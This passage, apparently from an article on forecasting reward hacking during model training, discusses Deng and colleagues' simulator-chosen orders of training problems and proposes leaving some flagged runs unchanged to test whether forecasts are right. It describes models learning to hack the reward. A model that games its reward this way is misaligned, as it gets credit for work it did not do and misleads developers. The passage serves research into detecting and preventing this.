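Deng and colleagues faced both problems when they used their simulator to choose the order of training problems. Accuracy before hacking began was 4.7% higher, in relative terms, with the four orders they chose than with the standard orders. The accuracy matters because a recipe could also delay hacking by slowing all learning. But they have no runs of the rejected orders for comparison.

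A developer can keep forecasts testable by leaving a random subset of the flagged runs unchanged. Suppose the method flags 20 small runs, and the developer changes the reward in ten of them. If hacking appears in eight of the unchanged runs and one of the changed ones, both the forecast and the fix are probably good. If it appears in one run of each group, the forecast was probably a false alarm. This test is practical with small models, but developers will be less willing to deliberately let their largest models learn to hack the reward.
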